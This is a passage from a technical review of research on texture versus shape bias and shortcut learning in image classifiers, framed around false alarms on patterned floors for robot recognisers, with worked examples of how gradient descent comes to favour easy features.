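### Edges without a whole shape

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) set texture against shape without using style transfer. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, gave the shape's label as its first choice for five of them and the texture's label for four. Its first choice for the other 31 matched neither. For an aeroplane with the fur of an otter, its first choice was "hatchet", followed by "nail" and "hook".

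In this experiment, texture got a higher probability than shape in 23 of the 40 images, but the result varied with the kind of object. Shape got the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects and only 3 of the 20 animals. This may be because a sofa can have almost any upholstery, while a leopard's coat is always much the same, so texture is a better guide to animals. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarizes the experiment as showing that the networks classified by texture, which is a stronger claim than these counts really support. Geirhos and colleagues also found a weaker texture bias in a control experiment with filled silhouettes than with their style-transfer images.

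Baker and colleagues then removed the misleading textures by testing VGG-19 and AlexNet on 40 outline drawings that people could easily name. Neither network's first choice was correct for any drawing. VGG-19 gave "envelope" as its first or second choice for 14 drawings and "corkscrew" for 10. The researchers think "envelope" came from training pictures of white envelopes with black writing. They also suggest that labels such as "hook" and "safety pin" arose because the network treated the drawn line as the object, rather than the area it enclosed. A robot's recogniser could similarly mistake the dark line along the rug's border for a cable.

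The networks did better with solid black silhouettes. VGG-19's five most probable labels included the correct one for 20 of the 40, so it was getting some information from the edges. The number fell to nine for red silhouettes and seven for white ones on black, so colour mattered too. The top five labels for a red cannon included "fire engine".

The last experiment tested whether VGG-19 relied on an object's whole outline or on short stretches of it. The researchers took six silhouettes that the network could recognise, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one version they cut up each silhouette and rearranged the parts. In another they kept the overall shape but gave it a jagged, saw-toothed edge. The network's top five labels still included the correct one for five of the six rearranged objects, and "sweatshirt" for the sixth, a shirt. It failed on all six jagged objects, and its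 labels for them often included curly-haired dogs such as poodles. People who saw each picture for one second correctly named 23% of the rearranged objects and 92% of the jagged ones.

This result comes from only six silhouettes and one network, so it is weak evidence for a general conclusion. But it suggests that a simple contrast between texture and shape is too coarse. Short pieces of edge can be evidence for an object, just as fur can, and VGG-19 seems to have made little use of how those pieces fitted together. A woven pattern can supply both kinds of local evidence, with texture from its surface and pieces of edge from the curves of its motifs.

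### Where the preference comes from

Experiments with stylised images had shown that training images affect texture bias, but robots' recognisers aren't trained on such images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the causes in ordinary training. They first tested whether shape is harder than texture for these networks to learn. One test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Convolution itself therefore didn't seem to be the cause, and replacing it with a form of attention hardly changed the shape bias of a ResNet-50, which was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% without.

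One cause of networks' reliance on texture is random cropping, a routine step in training. The network receives a rectangle cut at random from each picture, covering 8% to 100% of its area and enlarged to the standard size. This gives the network more varied examples. But a small crop from a picture of a dog may contain only fur, with "dog" still the correct label, so the network has to learn to recognise dogs from fur. Always using a crop from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, and the other three networks tested also moved towards shape. All four lost accuracy on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 falling from 76.6% to 70.7%.

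Changing the appearance of the training pictures also helped. Blurring a random half of them raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 25.2%. Applied alone to a random half, colour distortion raised it to 25.8% and added noise to 30.7%. Rotating the pictures by quarter turns made almost no difference. The effects added up, and a network trained with blurring, colour distortion, noise and larger crops reached 48.7%. Applying the changes more often took it to 55.2%, and training three times as long took it to 62.2%.

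That last network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 71.1%, 5.5 percentage points lower than that of the network it started from, but its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Designers who choose the version with the best ImageNet score may therefore get one that relies more on texture. Researchers are still studying how to measure and increase shape bias, for example in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

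Hermann and colleagues also varied the training objective, which is the task a network is trained to do. Training on labels might encourage a network to use texture, because telling apart similarly shaped dog breeds requires attention to their coats. The researchers therefore tested networks that had first learned their features without category labels. A ResNet-50 that learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for the version trained on labels. SimCLR, which trains a network to produce similar features for differently altered copies of the same picture, gave 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations as SimCLR reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective.

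AlexNet and ResNet-50 both labeled cue-conflict images mainly by texture, even though their inner layers also contained information about shape. The researchers froze networks trained on ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier on the features from an inner layer to identify either the shape or the texture of each image. With 16 categories, guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%. Using the corresponding layer of ResNet-50, it identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%.

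AlexNet lost some of its information about shape in its last layers, which combine features into a label. ResNet-50 lost some when it averaged its features over all positions in the image, much as a BagNet averages its patches. A network with a low shape bias can therefore still have information about shape. Changing how the final stage combines the same features may produce better answers, though the linear classifier had the advantage of training on cue-conflict images.

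### What the texture account predicts for a floor

Forced choice alone means only that a classifier will give a rug some label from its list. If the classifier relies on texture, the label should be a category whose training pictures contained patches like the rug's, provided such patches were uncommon in the other categories. An ImageNet classifier might label a shaggy rug a dog. A robot with no animals on its list can't make that mistake, but it might report a shoe if its training pictures of shoes included fleecy slippers. It might also mistake a ribbed weave for a sock, or a thin dark line on a pale background for a cable.

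If patterned carpets appeared behind shoes, cables and socks equally often in the training pictures, their texture predicted none of these objects, so using it as evidence would not have made the network more accurate. That may be why the BagNets did not use the forest behind the deer. A pattern is risky when it resembles the surface or edges of a listed object more than it resembles the usual backgrounds.

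The error should also be more likely when the pattern fills most of the image, leaving little other evidence of what the object is. In a recogniser that first draws a box and then classifies its contents, like the one Pantazis and Salvaris built for robot vacuums, the classifier may receive a crop that contains only rug. The label could also change as the robot approaches, because a patch of 33 pixels might cover a few tufts just in front of the robot but several whole medallions further away.

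An experiment could test whether texture produced a rug's wrong label or the classifier simply had to choose some label. The experimenter could cut a photograph of the rug into tiles, each large enough to contain the texture, and shuffle them. If texture produced the label, the label should usually stay the same after the shuffling. It should change if the experimenter instead smooths away the pile and leaves the outlines of the medallions intact. If the classifier was only forced to choose, there would be no particular reason to expect this pattern.

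None of these studies ran such an experiment on floors, and the 31 unexplained labels for Baker's silhouettes suggest that texture often fails to predict the exact name. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. With a "none of these" category, the network no longer has to pick a familiar object, but this would probably help with a furry rug only if the network had also trained on furry things that aren't dogs.

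## What the texture tests measure, and how newer models score

The evidence that convolutional networks prefer texture to shape rests largely on one number, the shape bias, which researchers calculate from a network's answers to cue-conflict images:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape and N_texture are the numbers of answers that name the shape's category and the texture's category.

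Shape bias counts only answers that match an image's shape or texture, so a classifier can score high while recognising little. Suppose a classifier labels 1,280 cue-conflict images and gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 480 others. Its shape bias is 200 / 800, or 25%. A nearly useless classifier that gives 20 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 1,240 others has a shape bias of 50%, although it recognised only a tenth as many shapes. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses cue accuracy, the share of all images for which a classifier names either category. Cue accuracy is 62.5% for the first classifier and about 3% for the second.

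This problem also occurs in practice. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes a network whose classification layer never trained and kept its random starting weights. The formula still produced percentages for shape and texture, but they varied erratically from category to category. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quantisation in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Quantisation stores a network's numbers less precisely and is a common way to fit a network onto a small processor like a robot's. As they reduced the precision of ImageNet networks from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell but shape bias rose, even though the networks hadn't become better at recognising shapes.

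The score also depends on which labels the test allows. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for an image, but the test allows only "cat" and "dog", the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 30% when only preselected categories counted. When all the networks' labels counted, the figures were 4% and 21%. These averages give a shape bias of 40% with the preselected categories and 16% with all the labels.

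### Faults in the cue-conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the test images favour texture. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. A network that adds up evidence from every position may choose the texture because there is more of it. The textures also contain colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may not depend on texture alone.

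In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the background by removing the texture outside each object's outline. Across 86 networks, this consistently raised shape bias, measured with a version of the score that corrects for accuracy. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the rise from training on stylised pictures. This supports Burgert's objection, because the networks themselves had not changed.

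The comparison with people has a different weakness, which is that the textures in the old images seem harder to recognise than the shapes. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. People can't choose a texture they don't recognise, so this probably explains part of their 96% shape bias. It may also explain why people still favoured shape when Geirhos and colleagues told them to name the texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that participants in that experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

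These faults probably make the gap between people and networks look larger than it is. The evidence that the older networks often followed texture still holds, because they gave many texture answers even for images whose textures people found hard to identify.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with an experiment that weakened one kind of information in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. Their test set had 50 photographs in each of 16 categories, mostly photographs that ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence.

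To disrupt an object's overall shape, the researchers cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, meaning the parts of an object and the pieces of its outline. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges fairly sharp. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw the same images, with each image shown for a fifth of a second, and chose from written category names or pressed a "not clear" button if they couldn't recognise the image.

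The table gives the accuracy that remained as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
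| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The finer shuffle removed almost three quarters of ResNet-50's accuracy, even though a 37-pixel tile of fur still contains fur after it moves. A network that depended mainly on texture should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much of its accuracy, so its design didn't make the weakness inevitable. MobileNetV3, which is small enough that a robot might plausibly use it, did worst.

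This conclusion fits awkwardly with the BagNets, which classified ImageNet pictures quite well from separate patches 33 pixels wide, so tiles 37 pixels wide evidently contain a lot of useful information. ResNet-50 may depend on features wider than a tile, or the false edges between shuffled tiles may confuse it. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling creates such artefacts.

They also found that reliance on texture depends on what the training images show. Smoothing texture reduced accuracy only slightly for networks trained on everyday photographs, but substantially for networks trained on aerial and satellite images, where categories such as fields have distinctive surfaces. A network trained to tell carpet from tile might likewise rely on texture more than one trained to find shoes.

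### How much damage each change does

A larger fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily show greater reliance, because one alteration may simply destroy more information than another. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They described each photograph with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, then calculated how far apart the 16 categories were compared with the spread within each category. If J is this ratio, the damage from an alteration is:

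damage = 1 − J(altered photographs) / J(original photographs)

For example, if J falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. The researchers then compared networks' accuracy under alterations to shape and texture that did similar damage.

All five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy when the texture was weakened than when the shape was distorted. This is the opposite of Burgert's result and suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

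But Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They distorted shape by warping the picture smoothly instead of shuffling tiles, and they weakened texture with Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter. Even at one representative setting, before any matching for damage, blur lowered accuracy more than warping did in four of the five networks. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. The choice of alterations may therefore account for much of the reversal. In Burgert's measurements, Gaussian blur also removed more shape information than the bilateral filter, so a network that relied on fine edges would also lose accuracy under blur.

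### What the researchers disagree about

The strongest defence of the original texture claim is that Burgert and colleagues tested something different. Geirhos and colleagues tested which cue determines the label when shape and texture conflict, whereas Burgert and colleagues tested how much a network needs each cue to recognise an ordinary photograph. ResNet-50 could need local shape to recognise a normal cat and still label a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Jiang and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, and their result gives the texture claim some further support.

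Older networks clearly chose texture more often than shape in the cue-conflict images. Researchers disagree about whether that preference shows what the networks rely on in ordinary recognition, and the answer so far depends on how experimenters remove each cue.

A bare rug contains no object whose shape could conflict with its pattern, so to cause a false alarm, the pattern alone must be enough to make a model name an object. The most relevant evidence comes from a test that Kim and colleagues built to replace the cue-conflict images. Instead of mixing shape and texture, they tried to isolate each one. The test has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as clocks, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral.

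Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet correctly named 63% of the texture images and 46% of the shape images when they could choose from all their labels. A network can therefore name an object from a patterned surface, even without the object's outline. The test can't show how often this would happen with a shoe or a cable, because the researchers chose ten categories with easily recognisable textures.

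If Burgert and colleagues are right, however, the outlines of a rug's motifs may cause more false alarms than its shaggy pile.

### Recognising an arrangement of parts

Kim and colleagues also replaced the shape-bias ratio with separate scores for shape and texture. For each image, a network gets 1 if it ranks the correct label first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. The average across images measures the network's sensitivity to a cue. A network that recognises nothing therefore scores low on both cues, even if its shape-bias ratio is balanced.

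Adversarial training trains a network on images with tiny changes calculated to make it fail. On the old test images, this raised shape bias even more than methods designed to teach shape, but on the new ones, which are scored separately for shape and texture, it didn't increase sensitivity to either. Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each kind of training, so those results aren't independent proof that the test is right.

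Doshi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with visual anagrams. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles, which might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. To make a pair, an image generator starts with noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, it calculates one correction that would make the image look more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged image look more like an elephant, then combines them.

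The test has 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal. A network scores on a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. Random guessing would do this for one pair in 81, or about 1.2%. Because both pictures contain the same tiles, a network can't tell them apart using only what is inside the tiles. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so features at the joins between tiles didn't help much. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%.

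Two vision transformers with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, about 75%, scored very differently. The one trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, and SigLIP, which learned by matching images with text, scored 77.8%. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, scored 61.1%, so a high score doesn't require image-text training. DINOv2's score fell sharply when parts of its middle layers couldn't use information from distant patches, but changed little when they could use only distant patches.

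Adversarial training and training on stylised pictures both raised shape bias substantially but hardly changed the anagram scores. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64. A high shape bias is therefore some evidence that a network recognises how an object's parts fit together, but a network can also score high on shape bias by relying less on texture.

### Transformers, text and scale

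Scores on the original cue-conflict test have risen well above the 22% of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. CLIP's ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match images with text, scored about 60%, and a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters reached 87%. Gavrikov and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that image-text training raised the shape bias of transformers but not of convolutional networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that using language to guide the training of image classifiers shifted them markedly towards shape, as measured on a modified set of small cue-conflict pictures.

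Not all of this improvement comes from the transformer design. In Burgert's experiment, the transformer trained without text kept about as much accuracy as ResNet-50 with modern training, and only the CLIP version came close to people on every alteration. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined how recent transformers separate an object from its background. Random textures had no effect on this separation in several models, including ones trained with labels, with text and with neither. These models can therefore find where an object ends without relying on texture, though texture may still influence how they name the object.

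Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, which combine an image network with a language model. The models had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8% when asked to choose from a list of categories. When asked for a short description instead, they averaged 63.9%, compared with 61.6% for the list, but they named the shape or texture category less often because some descriptions were too general.

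The researchers suggest that the language part makes these models favour shape more than the image network does alone, but their direct comparisons give only mixed support for this. Of 11 models compared with their own image networks, only four differed significantly, two favouring shape more and two favouring texture more. But rewording the question moved the shape bias to as low as 49% and as high as 72%, without much change in accuracy.

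No shape-bias scores seem to be available for the commercial models of 2026. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested slightly older ones on a related task, recognising silhouettes. GPT-4.1 correctly named 79% of 1,160 Pokémon characters from full-colour pictures and 49% from silhouettes. The score fell from 65% to 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 78% to 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Baranwal and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on silhouettes to a general reliance on texture, but the size of the drop varied widely with the pictures. Average accuracy for 16 openly available models fell from 41.4% to 6.2% on ImageNet objects, but only from 47.5% to 46.5% on a collection of thin objects. Silhouettes also remove colour, background, and every line inside the object, as well as texture. These silhouettes were white on black, and in Baker's experiments VGG-19 had more trouble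 with that format than with black on white. The results are good evidence that the models have difficulty with bare outlines, but weaker evidence that reliance on texture is the reason.

### Training that imitates infant eyesight

The highest shape bias among these studies came from changing the pictures a network sees early in training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gathered measurements of how human eyesight develops from birth to age 25, then trained networks on pictures that started blurred, nearly colourless and low in detail and gradually became normal.

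To imitate an infant's poor sensitivity to contrast, their program split each picture into wave patterns of different widths and deleted the weakest. This removed faint surface detail but kept the strong contrasts that outline large objects. The threshold for deletion fell as the network's simulated age rose.

The researchers trained three versions of ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories. The version that favoured shape most had a shape bias of 90%, compared with 34% for an ordinarily trained network. The version tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 70% and labelled 65.0% of ordinary pictures correctly, slightly more than the ordinarily trained network's 63.0%. The third version, a compromise between the two, had a shape bias of 83% but lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy.

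Contrast mattered most in a separate comparison, where changing it alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three changes together. The order also mattered, because showing the same range of alterations in random order produced fewer shape answers.

Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 scenes whose contents form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of them, while the most shape-biased version, trained on ImageNet, identified it in 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures identified it in only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. Lu and colleagues warn that a high score on the cue-conflict test doesn't necessarily mean that a network recognises shapes as people do.

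### Whether a higher shape bias prevents false alarms

None of these studies measured false alarms on patterns with no object present, so they don't show that a higher shape bias would reduce them. The closest evidence comes from Doshi and colleagues, who measured how much networks relied on the main object in a picture rather than on its background. This reliance correlated at only 0.32 with shape bias, compared with 0.76 for the anagram score. Recognising how parts fit together may therefore matter more than preferring shape to texture, although every picture in that test contained an object.

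A network that is better at recognising shapes could make some false alarms more likely. On IllusionBench, a network scores by naming a shape that the parts of a scene happen to form. The same skill could lead it to mistake an arrangement of medallions on a rug for an animal, or a dark oval for a shoe. Relying more on shape would probably help most with a shaggy rug that has no distinct motifs, and least with one whose motifs are shaped like household objects.

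To settle the question, researchers could train two object detectors identically, except for using a method that raises shape bias on one of them, and run both on photographs of bare patterned floors. They would need to set each detector's minimum confidence so that both found the same share of real cables and shoes. Otherwise, one detector might raise fewer false alarms only because it reported fewer objects overall.

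## Shortcut features and why training favours them

Furry texture is a shortcut feature for "dog" because it nearly always belonged to an animal in the training pictures, but it leads to the wrong label on a shaggy rug. Classifiers can also rely on the background, an object's position in the frame, or even a single pixel. Networks that control robots' movements learn shortcuts too.

### Different rules with the same test score

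Geirhos and colleagues describe a trained network as a decision rule that assigns a label to every possible image. Most possible rules fail even on the training images. Some overfit, which means they work on the training images but fail on new ones from the same source because they depend on accidents of the training set. Others work on both, including shortcuts and the rule the designers intended. Only the intended rule still works when the images change systematically.

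"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it could only guess when position no longer matched the label, because it had learned where the shapes appear rather than what they look like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on pictures with the original arrangement, because the moons were smaller.

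Two rules can differ in accuracy by at most the share of test pictures on which they give different answers. If a rule based on position and a rule based on shape agree on every picture the training source produces, a test set from that source can't distinguish them, however large it is. If they disagree on one picture in a hundred, their accuracies differ by at most one percentage point, which is easy to overlook.

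In ordinary photographs, shortcuts often come from real relationships. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can find most cows by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues note that a network may label a green, hilly landscape with no animals in it "a herd of grazing sheep". A robot might similarly report a shoe on an empty rug.

### Animals at new locations

Camera traps photograph passing animals automatically. Each camera stays in one spot, so its background hardly changes, and images from other cameras can test a classifier in places it hasn't seen. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, covering 15 animal categories. They trained a convolutional network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations.

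The network mislabelled 19.1% of whole images from the familiar locations and 41.0% from the new ones. When the images were cropped to the box around each animal, it mislabelled 8.1% from familiar locations and 19.6% from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

Cropping reduced the extra error from about 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that backgrounds caused part of it. But lighting and camera type also varied between locations, and the cropped images still contained some background, so the experiment doesn't isolate any one shortcut.

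Using all the available images from each training location, instead of half of them, raised accuracy on cropped images of animals at new locations only from 83.0% to 83.4%. Training on more pictures of a coyote in front of the same bush does little to reduce the network's reliance on the bush.

The object detectors did better than the classifiers. Their average precision fell only from about 77% at familiar locations to 71% at new ones, so location seems to matter less for finding an animal than for naming it. But when Beery and colleagues set the minimum confidence low enough to find 95% of the animals, only 1% of the detections were correct.

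### The same object on another background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed the background of pictures while keeping the object the same. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one test set, each new background came from a picture of the same category, so an insect might move from one leaf to another. In the other, the background came from a random category. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges in both sets, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

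Networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine broad categories. The researchers couldn't fully explain why the ImageNet networks lost less. Training on narrower categories reduced the loss slightly, and using sixteen times as much training data barely changed it.

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with the objects removed. These networks labelled about 40 to 50% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds contained a lot of information about the category.

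Some backgrounds had a much stronger effect than others. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made the network name the background's category instead of the object's. One insect background made the network label 52% of the objects from other categories as insects. Similarly, one rug pattern could cause many false alarms even if most patterns are harmless.

Training on pictures with random backgrounds was the most effective remedy. It raised accuracy on objects with random backgrounds by 17.3 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the original pictures. After this training, the networks were barely better than chance at naming the category from the background alone.

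### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests show the same dependence, though many of the models tested predate them. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the gaps, and pasted in other objects. They ranked the pasted objects by how much their categories differed from the original object's, as measured by the weights of ten classifiers. All 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, became less accurate as this difference grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched to the worst-matched objects.

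Six of the models also labelled the backgrounds with no object pasted in. On average, they named the missing object's exact category for 13.3% of the pictures, far more often than chance. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 categories most similar to the missing object. The filled-in areas may contain artefacts, but the result is fairly direct evidence that a scene can lead a classifier to name an object that usually appears there.

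The effect was less consistent indoors and in other human settings. In natural scenes, accuracy mostly fell as the mismatch grew, but in human environments it more often rose, which Bersch and colleagues could not fully explain. Results from leaves and grassland may therefore transfer poorly to living rooms.

Camera-trap classifiers have improved, partly because they now start from networks that learned general visual features from huge collections of unlabelled images. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) adapted two such classifiers to British wildlife and tested them on 20,212 images from a separate citizen-science project. The one built on DINOv2 reached 88.8% accuracy, and the one built on its successor, DINOv3, reached 90.6%. Training on a tenth of the pictures gave similar accuracy. But Fergus didn't run a matching test at the training locations, so these scores don't measure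 how much accuracy the classifiers lose in a new place.

*SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on animals from two regions of Japan and tested them on a third. With DINOv2 features, accuracy was 97.5% and 95.5% in two of the regions but 80.3% in the third, Wakayama. Another model sometimes labelled hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs in Wakayama as sika deer with 97 to 99% confidence. The regions differed in their mix of species as well as their surroundings, so the background may not be the main cause. The result still shows that good features don't guarantee similar accuracy everywhere.

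Vision-language models have similar difficulties with misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected mistakes by GPT-4o and kept those that misleading correlations seemed to have caused. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. Because the questions came from a model's failures, this score is weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use, and it doesn't cover the strongest models of 2026. Further training on varied examples of misleading cues raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement extended to kinds of cue absent from the training.

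### Why the first steps favour the easy feature

These results show that networks use shortcuts, but they don't explain why training favours a shortcut when a more reliable feature is available. To see how this can happen, suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from shoes using only two features, shape and texture. The label y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a shoe. The shape feature is always right but weak, with a value of 0.1 × y. The texture feature is ten times as strong but sometimes wrong, with a value of y in 95% of the pictures and −y in the other 5%.

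Logistic regression, a simple form of classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

score = w_shape × shape + w_texture × texture

A positive score means "dog". Training reduces the loss, which is ln(1 + exp(−y × score)) for each picture. Gradient descent, the step-by-step weight adjustment that also trains neural networks, increases each weight by the average of

y × feature × (1 − probability of the correct label)

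multiplied by a step size, here 1. Both weights start at zero, so the classifier initially gives each label a probability of 1/2. The first step therefore produces these weights:

w_shape = 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05

w_texture = 1/2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45

The weights are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.9. When the two features conflict in a picture, shape contributes 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, to the score, while texture contributes 0.45 × 1, or 0.45. Texture therefore contributes 90 times as much, although shape is more reliable. The small size of the shape feature reduces both its weight and the value that the weight multiplies.

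### What longer training changes

In this example, longer training eventually corrects the mistake. Texture gives the wrong answer in 5% of the pictures, so the loss on those pictures stays high and keeps increasing the shape weight. Texture still contributes more than 20 times as much as shape after 100 steps, but only about 2.5 times as much after 1,000. After about 2,400 steps, shape contributes more than texture, and the accuracy on the training pictures rises from 95% to 100%.

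Real training may not reach the point where the two contributions are equal. At that point, the shape weight is about 18 and the texture weight about 1.8. Designers often add a penalty for large weights, which discourages relying on shape. They may also stop training when accuracy on new pictures from the same source stops improving. In this example, that accuracy would stay at 95% for more than 2,000 steps.

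If texture were right in every training picture, longer training wouldn't help. Each step would increase the texture weight 10 times as much as the shape weight, so texture would always contribute 100 times as much as shape. The classifier learns to prefer shape only because texture is wrong in some pictures.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, created an extreme version of this situation using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They changed one pixel in every training picture, using the same position and colour for all the pictures in a category. A ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, scored only 15.6% on ordinary test pictures after training on the altered ones, compared with 94.0% for one trained normally. When they put one category's altered pixel into pictures from other categories, the network's label matched the pixel's category 72% of the time.

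The one-pixel change hadn't destroyed useful information, since a network trained on the unaltered pictures still labelled 99.5% of the altered ones correctly. Wu and colleagues found that the weights had changed much less when the one-pixel shortcut was available, and they suggest that gradient descent tends to reach solutions close to its starting weights.

### Three explanations for the preference

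*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) attributes the preference for shortcut features to their simplicity. A feature is simple if a straight boundary can separate the categories, and more complex if the boundary needs many pieces. The researchers joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that either half could determine the label. Networks relied on the digits and ignored the vehicles. The researchers also found that networks can ignore a complex feature even when it predicts the label better than the simple one.

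*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the image. In the example of dogs and shoes, shape is more predictive and texture is more available. The researchers varied the two properties separately in artificial data. Linear models showed relatively little bias towards the more available feature, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units made the bias appear.

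*Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts more of the blame on the loss function. Even when a model labels every training picture correctly, it can still reduce the usual loss by increasing the correct label's lead over the others. For logistic regression, this pushes the weights towards the smallest ones that give the correct label a sufficient lead on every training picture. The resulting model may use a strong shortcut for most pictures and memorise the exceptions.

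A small change to the earlier example shows this. Suppose five of 100 training pictures have a misleading texture, and every picture has a quirk of size 1 that appears in no other picture. The smallest weights that put every correct label ahead by at least 1 are about 1.65 for shape and 0.74 for texture, plus weights for the quirks. The classifier gets the five exceptions right by memorising their quirks. In a new picture whose texture and shape conflict, texture contributes 0.74 and shape only 0.17, so the classifier follows texture. More training no longer corrects this, even though shape indicated the correct label in every training picture.

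These explanations overlap, but they suggest different remedies. If simplicity is the problem, designers need to remove the simple cue from the data or make it unreliable. If availability matters more, they could also make the intended feature easier to extract, for example with better lighting. Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that favour models in which the correct label's score leads by the same amount on every picture. Texture can't easily provide such an even lead, because it helps with most pictures and hurts with the rest.

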